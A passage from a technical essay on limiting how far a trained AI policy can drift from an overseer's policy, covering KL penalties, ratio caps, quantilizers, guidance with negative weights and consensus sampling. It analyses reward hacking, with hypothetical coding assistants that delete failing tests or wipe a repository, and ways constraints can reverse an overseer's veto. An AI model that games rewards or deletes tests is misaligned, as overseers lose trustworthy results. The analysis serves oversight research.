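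With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and each silent exchange earned half a point because the sentiment model scored an empty reply as neutral. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same pattern with moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and rated Mixtral's own teacher better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track total divergence instead of divergence per token.

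If a policy always does something that the reference policy does with probability 1 in 22,000, its KL divergence from the reference is 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. The experiment shows that a language model trained under a modest KL budget can get stuck in a simple pattern that people rarely follow, but it doesn't test the theorem's premise that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. Silence is also a mild failure, and the evidence comes from only seven training runs, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little.

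The proposed remedy is to use a pessimistic imitator as the reference. For each action, this imitator takes the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the overseer assigns. Where the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. If a correct description of the overseer is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator's probability for an action x never exceeds o(x). Any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the overseer, and actions with zero probability under the overseer keep zero probability. Requests for help become rarer over time. But when the paper appeared, nobody knew how to compute such an imitator for a large model, and the guarantee that actions stay ruled out covers only probabilities of exactly zero. If the overseer's probability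 is one in a million, the earlier arithmetic still applies.

### Rewards with rare, enormous errors

A perfect reference doesn't solve the problem if the reward function is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if the reward of the reference's outputs is heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference, some policy reaches that average reward while staying within the limit.

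For example, suppose that a response from the reference has a reward above t with probability exp(−√t). A policy that produces rewards above 10,000 once in every thousand responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises the average reward by about 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.09 nats. A policy that produces rewards above one million once in every 100,000 responses also raises it by about 10, with a divergence of only 0.01 nats. The same gain therefore requires less divergence when the policy targets more extreme rewards. If the probability were exp(−t), a light tail, both policies would need about 10 nats.

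When the extreme rewards are errors, the true value of the responses may not improve. Raising β doesn't help in theory either, because the normalizing constant in the KL-optimum formula is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward at every β, so no optimum exists. Kwa and colleagues caution that these policies are only one family among many with high reward, and that actual training may not find them.

### Where the penalty works

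The same paper contains the best case for KL penalties. If the reward is the true value plus an independent error, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the average true value without limit.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether rewards are heavy-tailed in practice. Most of the reward distributions looked like bell curves, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. A policy that used the highest-reward sequence 1% of the time would gain 0.026 in average reward at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, far less than heavy tails would allow for the same divergence.

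Independence is the less plausible assumption. Earlier experiments had found that true quality eventually falls as a policy optimizes a learned reward, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because errors and true value are related. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of true value but is large only for mediocre responses, so selecting for ever higher reward selects mediocre responses. Light tails also protect only the average value. In the one-in-a-million example, the reward stays between 0 and 1 and so has no heavy tail, yet the probability of the forbidden response still rises to 99.8%.

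A large β does protect against a particular response if the developer knows how large the mistaken reward can be. To keep the forbidden response at or below 0.01%, β has to be at least 1/log(100), or about 0.22. But a β that large also limits progress on everything else. If a correct solution with a reference probability of 1% is the only rewarded response to some other prompt, the optimum gives it 99.6% at β = 0.1 but only 50% at β = 0.22. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) likewise notes that a weak penalty lets the policy exploit errors in the reward, while good results under a divergence penalty require a good reference or a good reward function.

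The one-in-a-million example is also extreme because no other response earns any reward. Suppose an honest solution with a reference probability of 1% also earns 1. The KL optimum then multiplies the probabilities of both responses by the same factor, so the forbidden one never exceeds 0.01%, however small β is. If the honest solution earns only 0.5, the forbidden response reaches 69% at β = 0.05. The danger therefore comes from responses that score higher under a flawed reward than anything the reference does fairly often.

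Equal rewards are typical when an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, accepts or rejects each response. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) find that the KL optimum gives too optimistic a picture of this kind of training. A change to the network that favours correct responses over rejected ones may favour hacks (wrong responses that pass the check) even more. Hacks can then become a larger share of accepted responses, which adds to the pressure for that share to grow further.

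Moya and colleagues also prove a limit on any remedy that uses only the training record. Two worlds that differ in which accepted responses are correct produce identical records, so an update that reduces hacks in one world reduces correct responses in the other. A KL penalty is such a remedy because it depends only on the policy and the check. It keeps hacks rare when the reference seldom hacks and the KL limit is tight, but it can't guarantee that hacks will fall without correct responses falling too. Auditing some accepted responses provides the missing information. In their experiments, a correction based on partial audits reduced hacks and increased correctness.

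### Capping the ratio

A ratio cap requires π(x) ≤ C · π_ref(x) for every response x. Adding up over the responses in an event A gives

P(A) ≤ C · P_ref(A)

where P is the probability under the new policy and P_ref the probability under the reference. The reward doesn't appear in this limit, so an error in the reward can't loosen it.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule of this kind, the quantilizer. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with an agent that tries to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks responses by reward and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the reference's probability. It then samples from the reference within that set, T. (If the last response would take the total past q, only part of its probability counts.) The bound follows directly:

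P(A) = P_ref(A and T) / q ≤ P_ref(A) / q

Although the forbidden response has the highest reward, its probability is 0.01% with q = 1% and 0.1% with q = 0.1%. These probabilities would be the same if its reward were a trillion.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference and outputs the one with the highest reward. The output can belong to A only if at least one of the n samples does, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the n separate probabilities:

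P(A) ≤ P_ref(A) + … + P_ref(A) = n · P_ref(A)

Best-of-100 therefore produces the forbidden response at most 0.01% of the time. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. A policy with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, all of it from making the forbidden response more likely, would produce that response 48% of the time, while best-of-1,000 produces it at most 0.1% of the time. So an operator who knows only a policy's KL divergence knows little about its rare risks.

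An engineer can approximate a quantilizer in much the same way, by drawing N samples and picking one at random from the k best. The expected number of samples in A is N · P_ref(A), so the probability of picking one from A is at most N · P_ref(A)/k. Best-of-n is the case k = 1. Neither method needs further training, but both multiply the compute needed for each response.

A ratio cap also limits the damage from rare, enormous errors. If harm is never negative, the average harm under the new policy is at most C times the average under the reference, however heavy the tail. Similarly, if an imitator gives some behaviour a small probability because it is uncertain, training can raise that probability by at most a factor of C. In the example with Δ = 20, a quantilizer with q = 1% over the agent's whole behaviour would limit the probability of the switch to reward-seeking to about 0.01%.

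The cap offers little protection against acts that the reference performs fairly often. If the reference deletes the test 1% of the time and a flawed reward favours deletion, a quantilizer with q = 1% deletes it every time. A shared ratio cap therefore works as an approximate veto on A only when C · P_ref(A) is acceptably small.

### From the average ratio to the largest

KL penalties and ratio caps are two ends of one family, the Rényi divergences. For an order α above 1,

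D_α(π‖π_ref) = log( Σ π(x)^α · π_ref(x)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1 this becomes KL(π‖π_ref). As α grows without limit it becomes the maximum divergence, the logarithm of the largest ratio π(x)/π_ref(x), so a limit on the maximum divergence is a ratio cap. The divergence never falls as α rises. For the one-in-a-million response, the same nominal budget means very different things:

| Order α | Divergence when the response rises to 9.5% | Highest probability within a budget of 1 nat |
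|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 1.0 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 9.1 | 0.13% |
| Infinite (maximum) | 11.5 | 0.00027% |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this family to the heavy-tail problem in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They prove that a budget of any order above 1 limits the gain in average reward when the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale, for some positive θ. The theorem covers the earlier example, where the first policy's divergence is 0.09 nats at order 1 but 86 at order 2. It doesn't cover heavier tails that fall only as a power of t.

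The best policy under such a budget is usually

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · (r(x) − t)^(1/(α−1)) for rewards above a threshold t, and zero otherwise

At order 2, a response's weight grows in proportion to its reward above the threshold. As the order α grows without limit, the exponent approaches zero and every response above the threshold keeps its reference weight, which makes the policy a quantilizer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which included artificially heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on a reward model, higher-order penalties kept the learned reward closer to a more trustworthy reward than the KL penalty did.

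### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence, χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(x)²/π_ref(x) − 1, is the average of the ratio π(x)/π_ref(x) under the new policy, minus one. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals log(1 + χ²). If the reward's root-mean-square error on the reference's outputs is e, then its average absolute error on the new policy's outputs is at most e · √(1 + χ²).

A reward model that is wrong by 1 on the one-in-a-million response and right on all others has e = 0.001, so it would pass most tests on the reference's outputs. When training raises that response's probability to 9.5%, the average error becomes 0.095. The bound gives the same figure, because √(1 + χ²) is about 95 and 0.001 × 95 = 0.095.

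Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, combine a chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy makes a response at most about 1 + R/β times as probable as the reference does, compared with up to exp(R/β) times under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11 with the combined penalty and 22,026 with KL alone. The combined penalty lets the forbidden response rise to about 9 in a million at β = 0.1 and 18 in a million at β = 0.05. At β = 0.05, KL alone lets it rise to 99.8%. The combined penalty is still weaker than a fixed cap, because its limit grows with the reward. At β = 0.1, a mistaken reward of 1,000 instead of 1 would allow a ratio of about 10,000.

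The paper's main example shows how missing data can lead a policy trained with a KL penalty to favor a bad action. The reference policy takes a safe action, worth 0.5, half the time. It takes a good action worth 1 and a bad action worth 0 with probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of human comparisons. With n = 10,000, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare action appears in the data, and the learned reward may then swap their values. If it does, a KL penalty with β = 0.05 puts 69% of the probability on the bad action. The combined penalty puts about 0.05% on the bad action and nearly all the rest on the safe one.

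Huang and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, χPO, by changing one line of DPO, a popular method that trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They tested both methods on summarization with a one-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o to judge the summaries against a baseline. After one pass through the data at β = 0.05, a standard setting, the win rates were nearly equal, at 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO. After four passes, they were 48.0% and 38.0%. When β was lowered to 0.005, which weakens the penalty, the win rates after four passes were 51.6% for χPO and 0.5% for DPO. χPO's advantage appeared mainly when training went on too long or the penalty was too weak.

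Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach chi-squared from another direction. They assume that the reward in use, the proxy, has a correlation r with the true reward on the reference's behaviour. Measuring each reward in its own standard deviations under the reference, they prove that

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ) / r

Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If χ² = 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5. If χ² = 4, the guarantee falls to −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference.

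Here χ² compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. For a chatbot that gives a single response, this is the same as comparing responses. The difference between comparing occupancy measures and comparing individual actions matters for an agent that acts over many steps, because small changes in each action can lead to situations that the reference policy never reaches.

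Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings, using the best strength they found for each penalty. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the reference policy scored −72.6 on the true reward and training without a penalty scored −599 (in thousands). A KL penalty on actions scored −73.4, no better than the reference. With penalties on occupancy measures, KL scored −48.9 and chi-squared −47.6. In chatbot training, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, chi-squared scored 16.94, KL 16.81, the reference 16.37 and training without a penalty 9.16. KL did better than chi-squared in a pandemic simulation, and chi-squared was clearly better in a small gridworld. Outside chatbot training, whether the penalty applied to actions or occupancy measures generally mattered more than which divergence it used. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated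 Proxies* (2026) extends this framework using robust optimization.

### The cost in reward

To compare costs, one can adjust each rule until the forbidden response has a probability of about 0.01%. The last column of the table concerns a separate prompt, where an honest solution with a reference probability of 1% is the only response that earns the reward of 1:

| Rule | Setting | Forbidden response | Honest solution |
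|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | q = 1% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Chi-squared plus KL | β = 0.01 | 0.01% | 93% |
| Best-of-n | n = 100 | 0.01% | 63% |
| KL alone | β = 0.22 | 0.01% | 50% |

The quantilizer comes first because it is the best possible policy under a ratio cap. Any policy with a cap of 1/q must spread its probability over responses that make up at least a fraction q of the reference's probability, and the quantilizer uses the fraction with the highest rewards. Its advantage disappears for rarer solutions. A solution that the reference produces once in 10,000 attempts rises to only about 1% under all four rules.

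With a cap of 100, no policy can reliably do what the reference does less than 1% of the time, whether the act is a disaster or a brilliant repair. This is a serious drawback if the model is meant to outperform its overseer. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar loss in their own proposal, which they expect to allow decent superhuman performance but not the best possible.

A looser cap has a drawback when the reward contains errors. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases where the true reward of best-of-n falls short of the best policy's by at least a constant times √n · e, up to a fixed maximum. Here e is again the error of the reward model. A larger sample is more likely to contain a bad response that the reward model overrates. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 makes this lower bound on the shortfall ten times as large, unless it reaches the maximum first.

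## Guidance and negative weights

Guidance compares two models while the system is running. The more probability the first model gives an outcome relative to the second, the more probable guidance makes that outcome. It does this by giving the second model a negative weight, which linear and geometric pooling don't allow. Unlike a ratio cap, guidance sets no fixed limit on how far an outcome's probability can rise.

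### Classifier-free guidance

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates the score, which here means the direction in which the log-probability of the noisy image rises fastest. Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in 2022, uses two estimates. The conditional one, p_cond, takes the user's prompt into account, and the unconditional one, p_uncond, ignores it. The sampler then follows the combination

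w · score_cond + (1 − w) · score_uncond

Adding scores corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the distribution this formula names is

c(x) ∝ p_cond(x)^w · p_uncond(x)^(1−w)

Here w is the guidance strength. When w is between 0 and 1, the formula is an ordinary geometric pool. When w is above 1, the exponent on the unconditional model is negative, so the formula divides by that model's probabilities. For example, w = 3 gives p_cond³ / p_uncond².

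Suppose 80% of the conditional model's images match the prompt "a red car", compared with 1% of the unconditional model's. If we treat "match" and "no match" as the only outcomes, w = 2 gives them weights of 0.8²/0.01 = 64 and 0.2²/0.99 ≈ 0.04. After normalizing, the share of images that don't match falls from 20% to about 0.06%.

Classifier-free guidance is still the default method for conditional generation in diffusion models (Jiang and Ma, 2026, *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*). Recent variants mostly change the negative model or the timing. Autoguidance replaces the unconditional model with a weaker version of the main one, and interval guidance applies guidance only at intermediate noise levels.

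### The same formula in language models

Several methods steer a language model in this way, by adding and subtracting the logits of other models:

- DExperts, from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, adds an "expert" trained on desirable text and subtracts an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text.
- Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, subtract a small "amateur" model from a large "expert", because faults such as repetition are more common in small models.
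- Emulated fine-tuning, from Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, takes the change that fine-tuning made to a small model and applies it to a large one. Proxy tuning, from Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, uses the same formula.

| Method | Weight of an outcome before rescaling | Sum of exponents |
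|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | conditional^w / unconditional^(w−1) | 1 |
| DExperts | base · (expert / anti-expert)^α | 1 |
| DExperts without an expert | base^(1+α) / anti-expert^α | 1 |
| Contrastive decoding | expert / amateur | 0 |
| Proxy tuning, emulated fine-tuning | large untuned · small tuned / small untuned | 1 |

DExperts without an expert is classifier-free guidance with w = 1 + α. When the exponents add up to one and the models agree, pooling them returns the same distribution. In contrastive decoding the exponents add up to zero, so when the models agree, every token gets the same score. Li and colleagues give the example of "unicorn", which their models split into two tokens. After the first token, both models give the second a probability of about 0.99, yet its score is close to zero and lower than the scores of bad continuations.

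Dividing by a bad model can greatly reduce toxic output. In one DExperts experiment, each method continued 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times. The chance that a prompt got at least one toxic continuation was 52% for GPT-2 alone and 46% for the non-toxic expert alone. DExperts with α = 2 reduced it to 13%. Without the expert, DExperts reduced it to 19%, but the text was less fluent and less varied.

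Proxy tuning used a pair of 7-billion-parameter models to steer the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. On average, this closed 88% of the gap between that model and its directly tuned version on tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. It closed less of the gap on school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% after direct tuning. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mostly of historical interest.

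### Dividing out a shared start

Emulated fine-tuning has the multiplicative pooling form o · m / s, where o is the small tuned model, m is the large untuned model and s is the small untuned model. Mitchell and colleagues derive it from the KL optimum, in which fine-tuning multiplies a model's probabilities by exp(r/β), up to a constant. Dividing the small tuned model by the small untuned one recovers that factor, again up to a constant. Multiplying the large model by it gives the policy that fine-tuning the large model with the same reward and β would have produced.

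Dietrich and List derive the same rule from individualwise Bayesianity, the axiom about updating one party before pooling. They prove that only multiplicative rules satisfy this axiom. In emulated fine-tuning, the update is the small model's training. The match is imperfect because the rule assumes that o and m both started from s, and a large model doesn't start from a small one.

Classifier-free guidance is a case of Koliander and colleagues' more general version of multiplicative pooling, which gives each source k any real weight w_k and the shared start the weight 1 − Σw_k. This becomes the guidance formula when the conditional model is the only source and the unconditional model is the shared start. Guidance with w = 2 therefore gives the same result as multiplicatively pooling two copies of the conditional model, as if two sources with separate evidence had reported the same distribution.

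For the coding assistant, the simplest choice of s is uniform, which leaves only the product of the two policies:

- Rewrite the function: 0.01 · 0.98 = 0.0098
- Revert the last change: 0.98 · 0.01 = 0.0098
- Delete the test: 0.01 · 0.01 = 0.0001

These add up to 0.0197, so the assistant deletes the test about 0.5% of the time, half as often as under either policy. But combining the policies can also make deletion more likely. If each policy gave the other's preferred repair 0.1% instead of 1%, the assistant would delete the test 4.8% of the time.

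The result also depends heavily on s. If s is uniform, deletion starts with a probability of one third, so the rule counts both policies as having moved away from it. Suppose instead that both policies come from a base model that has a small chance of deleting the test and splits the remaining probability evenly between the two repairs. If that chance is 1%, the combined policy deletes the test 20% of the time. If it is 0.01%, the combined rate is 96%, because the rule treats each policy's rise from 0.01% to 1% as separate evidence in favour of deletion. It is wrong to treat the rises this way when two training runs have picked up the same bad habit.

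### How a negative weight reverses a veto

The 96% comes from dividing by a very small number, and stronger guidance makes this effect worse. Let p₊ be the model with the positive weight and p₋ the model with the negative weight. With w = 3, two outcomes compare as follows:

| Outcome | p₊ | p₋ | p₊³ / p₋² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare under both models | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |
| Common under both models | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

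If the two models agree closely on everything else, the rare outcome ends up with 99.9% of the probability, even though neither model gave it more than 0.1%. If p₋ is the overseer's policy, an act to which the overseer gives almost no probability becomes almost certain, and the closer the overseer's probability is to zero, the larger the act's weight. At exactly zero, the formula is undefined. Koliander and colleagues exclude this case by requiring every distribution to be positive and the weighted ratios to be bounded. Softmax models meet both conditions on a finite vocabulary, but the bound can be too large to keep such an act from becoming almost certain.

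The overseer's policy must therefore never have the negative weight. A designer is unlikely to choose this on purpose but could cause it by extrapolating. For example, an engineer who wants to see the effect of a KL penalty one third as strong, without retraining, could use the earlier formula for changing β, which gives the tuned policy an exponent of 3 and the reference an exponent of −2. If the reference represents the overseer, a response whose probability training has raised from one in a million to one in a thousand could become almost certain.

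It seems safer to divide by a model that is known to be bad, but this can fail too. A bad model may give an act a low probability only because its training data never contained it. Suppose an engineer trains an anti-expert on records of assistants that delete tests, and combines it with a base model using w = 3:

| Action | Base model | Anti-expert | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the function | 98% | 5% | 79% |
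| Revert the last change | 1% | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Delete the test | 1% | 90% | 0.0000003% |
| Wipe the whole repository | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion | 21% |

The guidance nearly eliminates deletion, as the engineer intended. But it also makes the assistant wipe the repository about one time in five, because the anti-expert is even less likely than the base model to wipe it.

### The plausibility cutoff

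Li and colleagues encountered this problem with real models. In one example, the large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the small model gave it 8 in 100 trillion. The ratio, almost 40,000, was higher than for any sensible continuation, so the formula alone would have selected "NetMessage".

Their safeguard is a plausibility cutoff. Before comparing the models, the program discards every token whose probability under the expert is less than a fraction α of the expert's most probable token:

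keep x only if p_expert(x) ≥ α · max p_expert

(This α is unrelated to the exponent in DExperts.) Li and colleagues set α to 0.1 throughout. If the expert's most likely token has a probability of 50%, the cutoff removes every token below 5%, including "NetMessage". The cutoff also solves the "unicorn" problem, because when the expert gives a token a probability of 99%, no other token passes and the comparison has no effect. With the cutoff in place, human judges preferred the method's text for coherence 2.6 times as often as they preferred text from nucleus sampling, a standard alternative.

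The cutoff guarantees that no token below the threshold can appear, whatever the negative model's probabilities are. It also implies a ratio cap. A token that passes has an expert probability of at least α · max p_expert, and its final probability can't exceed 1, so

c(x) / p_expert(x) ≤ 1 / (α · max p_expert)

With α = 0.1, a token can become at most 20 times as probable when the expert's most probable token has a probability of 50%, but up to 500 times when that probability is 2%. The protection is therefore weakest where the expert spreads its probability over many tokens. It also limits each token separately, and these factors multiply over a whole response.

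In the repository example, a cutoff of 0.1 on the base model's actions would leave only rewriting, while a cutoff of 0.001 would keep both repairs and still block wiping the repository. Deletion would also pass the lower cutoff, but the anti-expert would keep it very rare.

DExperts has a similar safeguard, but its cutoff applies to the base model. In the toxicity experiment, the program first kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the base model's probability. This removes tokens that are unlikely under the base model, but not those to which the expert gives almost no probability. Suppose the base model gives a token 10%, the expert one in a billion and the anti-expert one in a trillion. The token can pass the filter, and with an exponent of 2, the ratio of expert to anti-expert then multiplies its weight by a million. The proxy-tuning formula has no cutoff. Its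 developers note that it can make even extremely unlikely tokens the most probable, which they consider an advantage because it lets a large model adopt an answer format it would otherwise almost never produce.

For oversight, the cutoff should apply to the overseer's policy, where it turns very small probabilities into zeros. However, it also blocks acts that the overseer would allow but rarely performs. In the running example, the overseer gives rewriting and deletion 1% each, so any cutoff that blocks deletion also blocks rewriting. A cutoff is useful only if o reflects what the overseer permits and not just what the overseer usually does.

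### Why guided diffusion misses its target

A language model can apply these formulas exactly at each token, because it can compute and rescale the probability of every token in its vocabulary. A diffusion model can't do this for images, and the images it produces don't follow the distribution the guidance formula defines.

The sampler combines the two models at every noise level, but combining two noisy distributions gives a different result from combining the originals and then adding noise. Suppose the conditional and unconditional distributions are bell curves centred on zero, with variances 1 and 2. With w = 3, the formula gives a bell curve with variance 0.5, and adding noise of variance 1 would raise that to 1.5. The sampler instead combines the two noisy curves, whose variances are 2 and 3, and gets a variance of 1/(3/2 − 2/3) = 1.2, so the curve it aims at is too narrow at that noise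 level.

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, worked out the final result for this example with two standard samplers. DDPM adds fresh random noise at each step, and DDIM is deterministic. Without guidance, the two produce the same distribution. With guidance, their formulas give these variances:

| Guidance strength w | Distribution named by the formula | DDPM | DDIM |
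|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Both samplers produce less varied outputs than the formula implies, and the gap is much larger for DDIM. In a second example with two separate clusters, both samplers also shift the average, and DDIM's output is no longer a bell curve.

Jiang and Ma derived the exact distribution for deterministic guidance. It is the distribution named by the formula, multiplied by

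exp( −½ · w(w − 1) · D(x) )

and rescaled. D(x) is the squared difference between the two models' scores, weighted by the noise rate and added up along the path that leads to image x. For w above 1, the sampler therefore produces too few of the images whose paths pass through regions where the models disagree strongly.

In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solved a case closer to practice, in which the conditional distribution has several clusters and the unconditional one is a single broad curve. Guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre by w, which exaggerates the cluster's distinctive features. It also concentrates the outputs, up to a limit, around the image the sampler would produce from a starting noise of exactly zero. The researchers found both effects in large pretrained image models.

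A limit proved from the guidance formula therefore doesn't automatically hold for the images. An overseer who needs that limit has to measure the sampler's actual output or correct the sampler.

### Corrected samplers

Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, correct the error by running many samples at once. At each step, the program moves every sample using the guided score. It then gives each sample a weight that grows with the squared difference between the two models' scores, copies samples with high weights and drops those with low ones. The logarithm of the weight has the same form as Jiang and Ma's correction but the opposite sign, so the weighting restores the images that plain guidance makes too rare. If the scores are exact, the result approaches the named distribution as the number of samples grows. Computing the weights adds almost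 no work, because guidance already needs both scores.

One test of the corrected sampler used Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, with eight prompts that each asked for two objects in two different colours. On GenEval, which checks whether an image follows its prompt, plain guidance at the default strength of 7.5 scored 0.16 and the corrected sampler at a strength of 5.5 scored 0.27. On ImageReward, an automatic estimate of human preference, plain guidance scored 0.87 and the corrected sampler 0.94. But the correction needed a batch of 64 samples for each finished image, because the images within a batch came out almost identical. A version with reduced weights gave more variety and scored 0.28 on GenEval and 1.13 on ImageReward, but it no longer follows the exact correction. These results are only weak evidence that the correction itself improves images, because there were so few prompts,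 the guidance strengths differed and the corrected sampler used far more computation.

A physics test gives better evidence of accuracy because the correct distribution is known. The researchers trained a model of 13 interacting particles at one temperature and sampled it at a lower one, which means raising its distribution to the power 2.5. With one of their samplers, the correction reduced the error in the distances between particles from 0.189 to 0.048.

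They also multiplied two models to design molecules that should bind to two proteins at once. Over 14 protein pairs, the average product of the two predicted binding scores was 64.3 for an earlier method that averages the models' scores, 68.1 for a sharpened product without the correction, and 75.5 with it. Diversity fell from 0.88 to 0.81 with the correction.

Later papers extend the theory and add methods. *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) shows that resampling still targets the correct distribution when how well a noisy image fits the condition can only be estimated, provided the estimates are never negative and are right on average. *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (2026) studies the target exp(λ · r(x)) times the original distribution, which is the KL optimum with λ = 1/β. *Interacting particle guidance for sampling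 reward-tilted generative priors* (2026) describes two alternatives to resampling. One estimates the correct guidance directly, using models that turn a noisy image into a finished one in a single step. The other repeatedly adjusts the starting noise and becomes exact if it runs for long enough.

All of these methods make a sampler follow its target more closely, whatever the target is. If the formula gives the overseer a negative weight, a corrected sampler will reproduce the reversed veto more accurately, so it still needs a cutoff.

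## Acting only where the policies agree, and abstaining otherwise

Guidance can raise an action's probability far above what either model gives it. The opposite approach gives each action the smaller of its two probabilities, min{o(x), m(x)}. For the coding assistant, deleting the test, reverting and rewriting each get 0.01. Their sum, 0.03, is the overlap of the two policies, the probability they place on the same outcomes. A designer then has to decide what the assistant does in the other 97% of cases.

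One choice is pointwise-minimum pooling, which takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each action and divides it by the overlap so that the results add up to one. Each of the three actions then gets 33%, so the combination deletes the test in a third of all failures, even though each policy deletes it only 1% of the time. Under geometric pooling, the figure is 4.8%. The pointwise minimum is the limit of the power-mean family as α goes to minus infinity, so it favours agreed outcomes more than any other member.

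The other choice is to leave the probabilities as they are and abstain 97% of the time. The assistant then deletes the test in 1% of cases, and for any event A,

c(A) = Σ min{o(x), m(x)} ≤ min{ o(A), m(A) }, with the sum running over A

This guarantee is stronger than the shared cap, because the combined policy's rate can't exceed the safer policy's. The veto also holds. Rescaling breaks the cap because it multiplies every probability by one over the overlap, here a factor of 33.

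### Keeping a model from copying

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) proposed the rule in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* to stop models from reproducing protected works in their training data. They split the data into two halves so that each work appears in only one, train a model on each half, and combine the two models by the rescaled minimum. If one model has memorized a passage, the other would produce it only by chance, so the smaller of the two probabilities is tiny. In their example, each model outputs its own memorized text half the time and the two otherwise behave the same, and the combined model never outputs either text.

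A model meets their standard, near access-freeness, at level k if, for every protected work, no output is more than 2^k times as probable as it would be under a "safe" model that never saw the work. The rescaled minimum meets this standard with 2^k equal to one over the overlap.

Rescaling does little harm here because only one of the two models has memorized any given text. But both of the assistant's policies tend to delete the test, so rescaling concentrates probability on that action. The method therefore suits faults that two systems are unlikely to share.

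Vyas and colleagues tried a related procedure on an image generator. They added many copies of two pictures to its training data, then rejected any output whose probability under the generator was too high relative to its probability under at least one of two other models, each trained on a separate half of the data. The procedure discarded 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 images that passed was a copy.

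The guarantee covers one prompt at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a near access-free model can still let a user extract protected text word for word, either through many prompts that each reveal a few bits or through one prompt that describes the work's unprotected ideas. Risk also accumulates when a limit applies to each of an agent's actions separately. An assistant with a 1% chance of deleting a test at each decision has about a 63% chance of deleting at least one over 100 independent decisions.

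### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extended the idea to any number of sources, some of which may be malicious. The operator has k distributions and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. A whole number R limits the attempts. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k sources at random and draw a response y from it.
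2. Look up the probability that each of the k sources gives y, and sort these from smallest to largest.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest, divided by the average of all k.
4. If y fails, start again. After R failures, abstain.

With one overseer and one model, k = 2 and s = 1. If the algorithm draws a rewrite or a revert, it accepts it with probability 0.01/0.495, or about 2%. It always accepts a deletion, because both policies give deletion the same probability.

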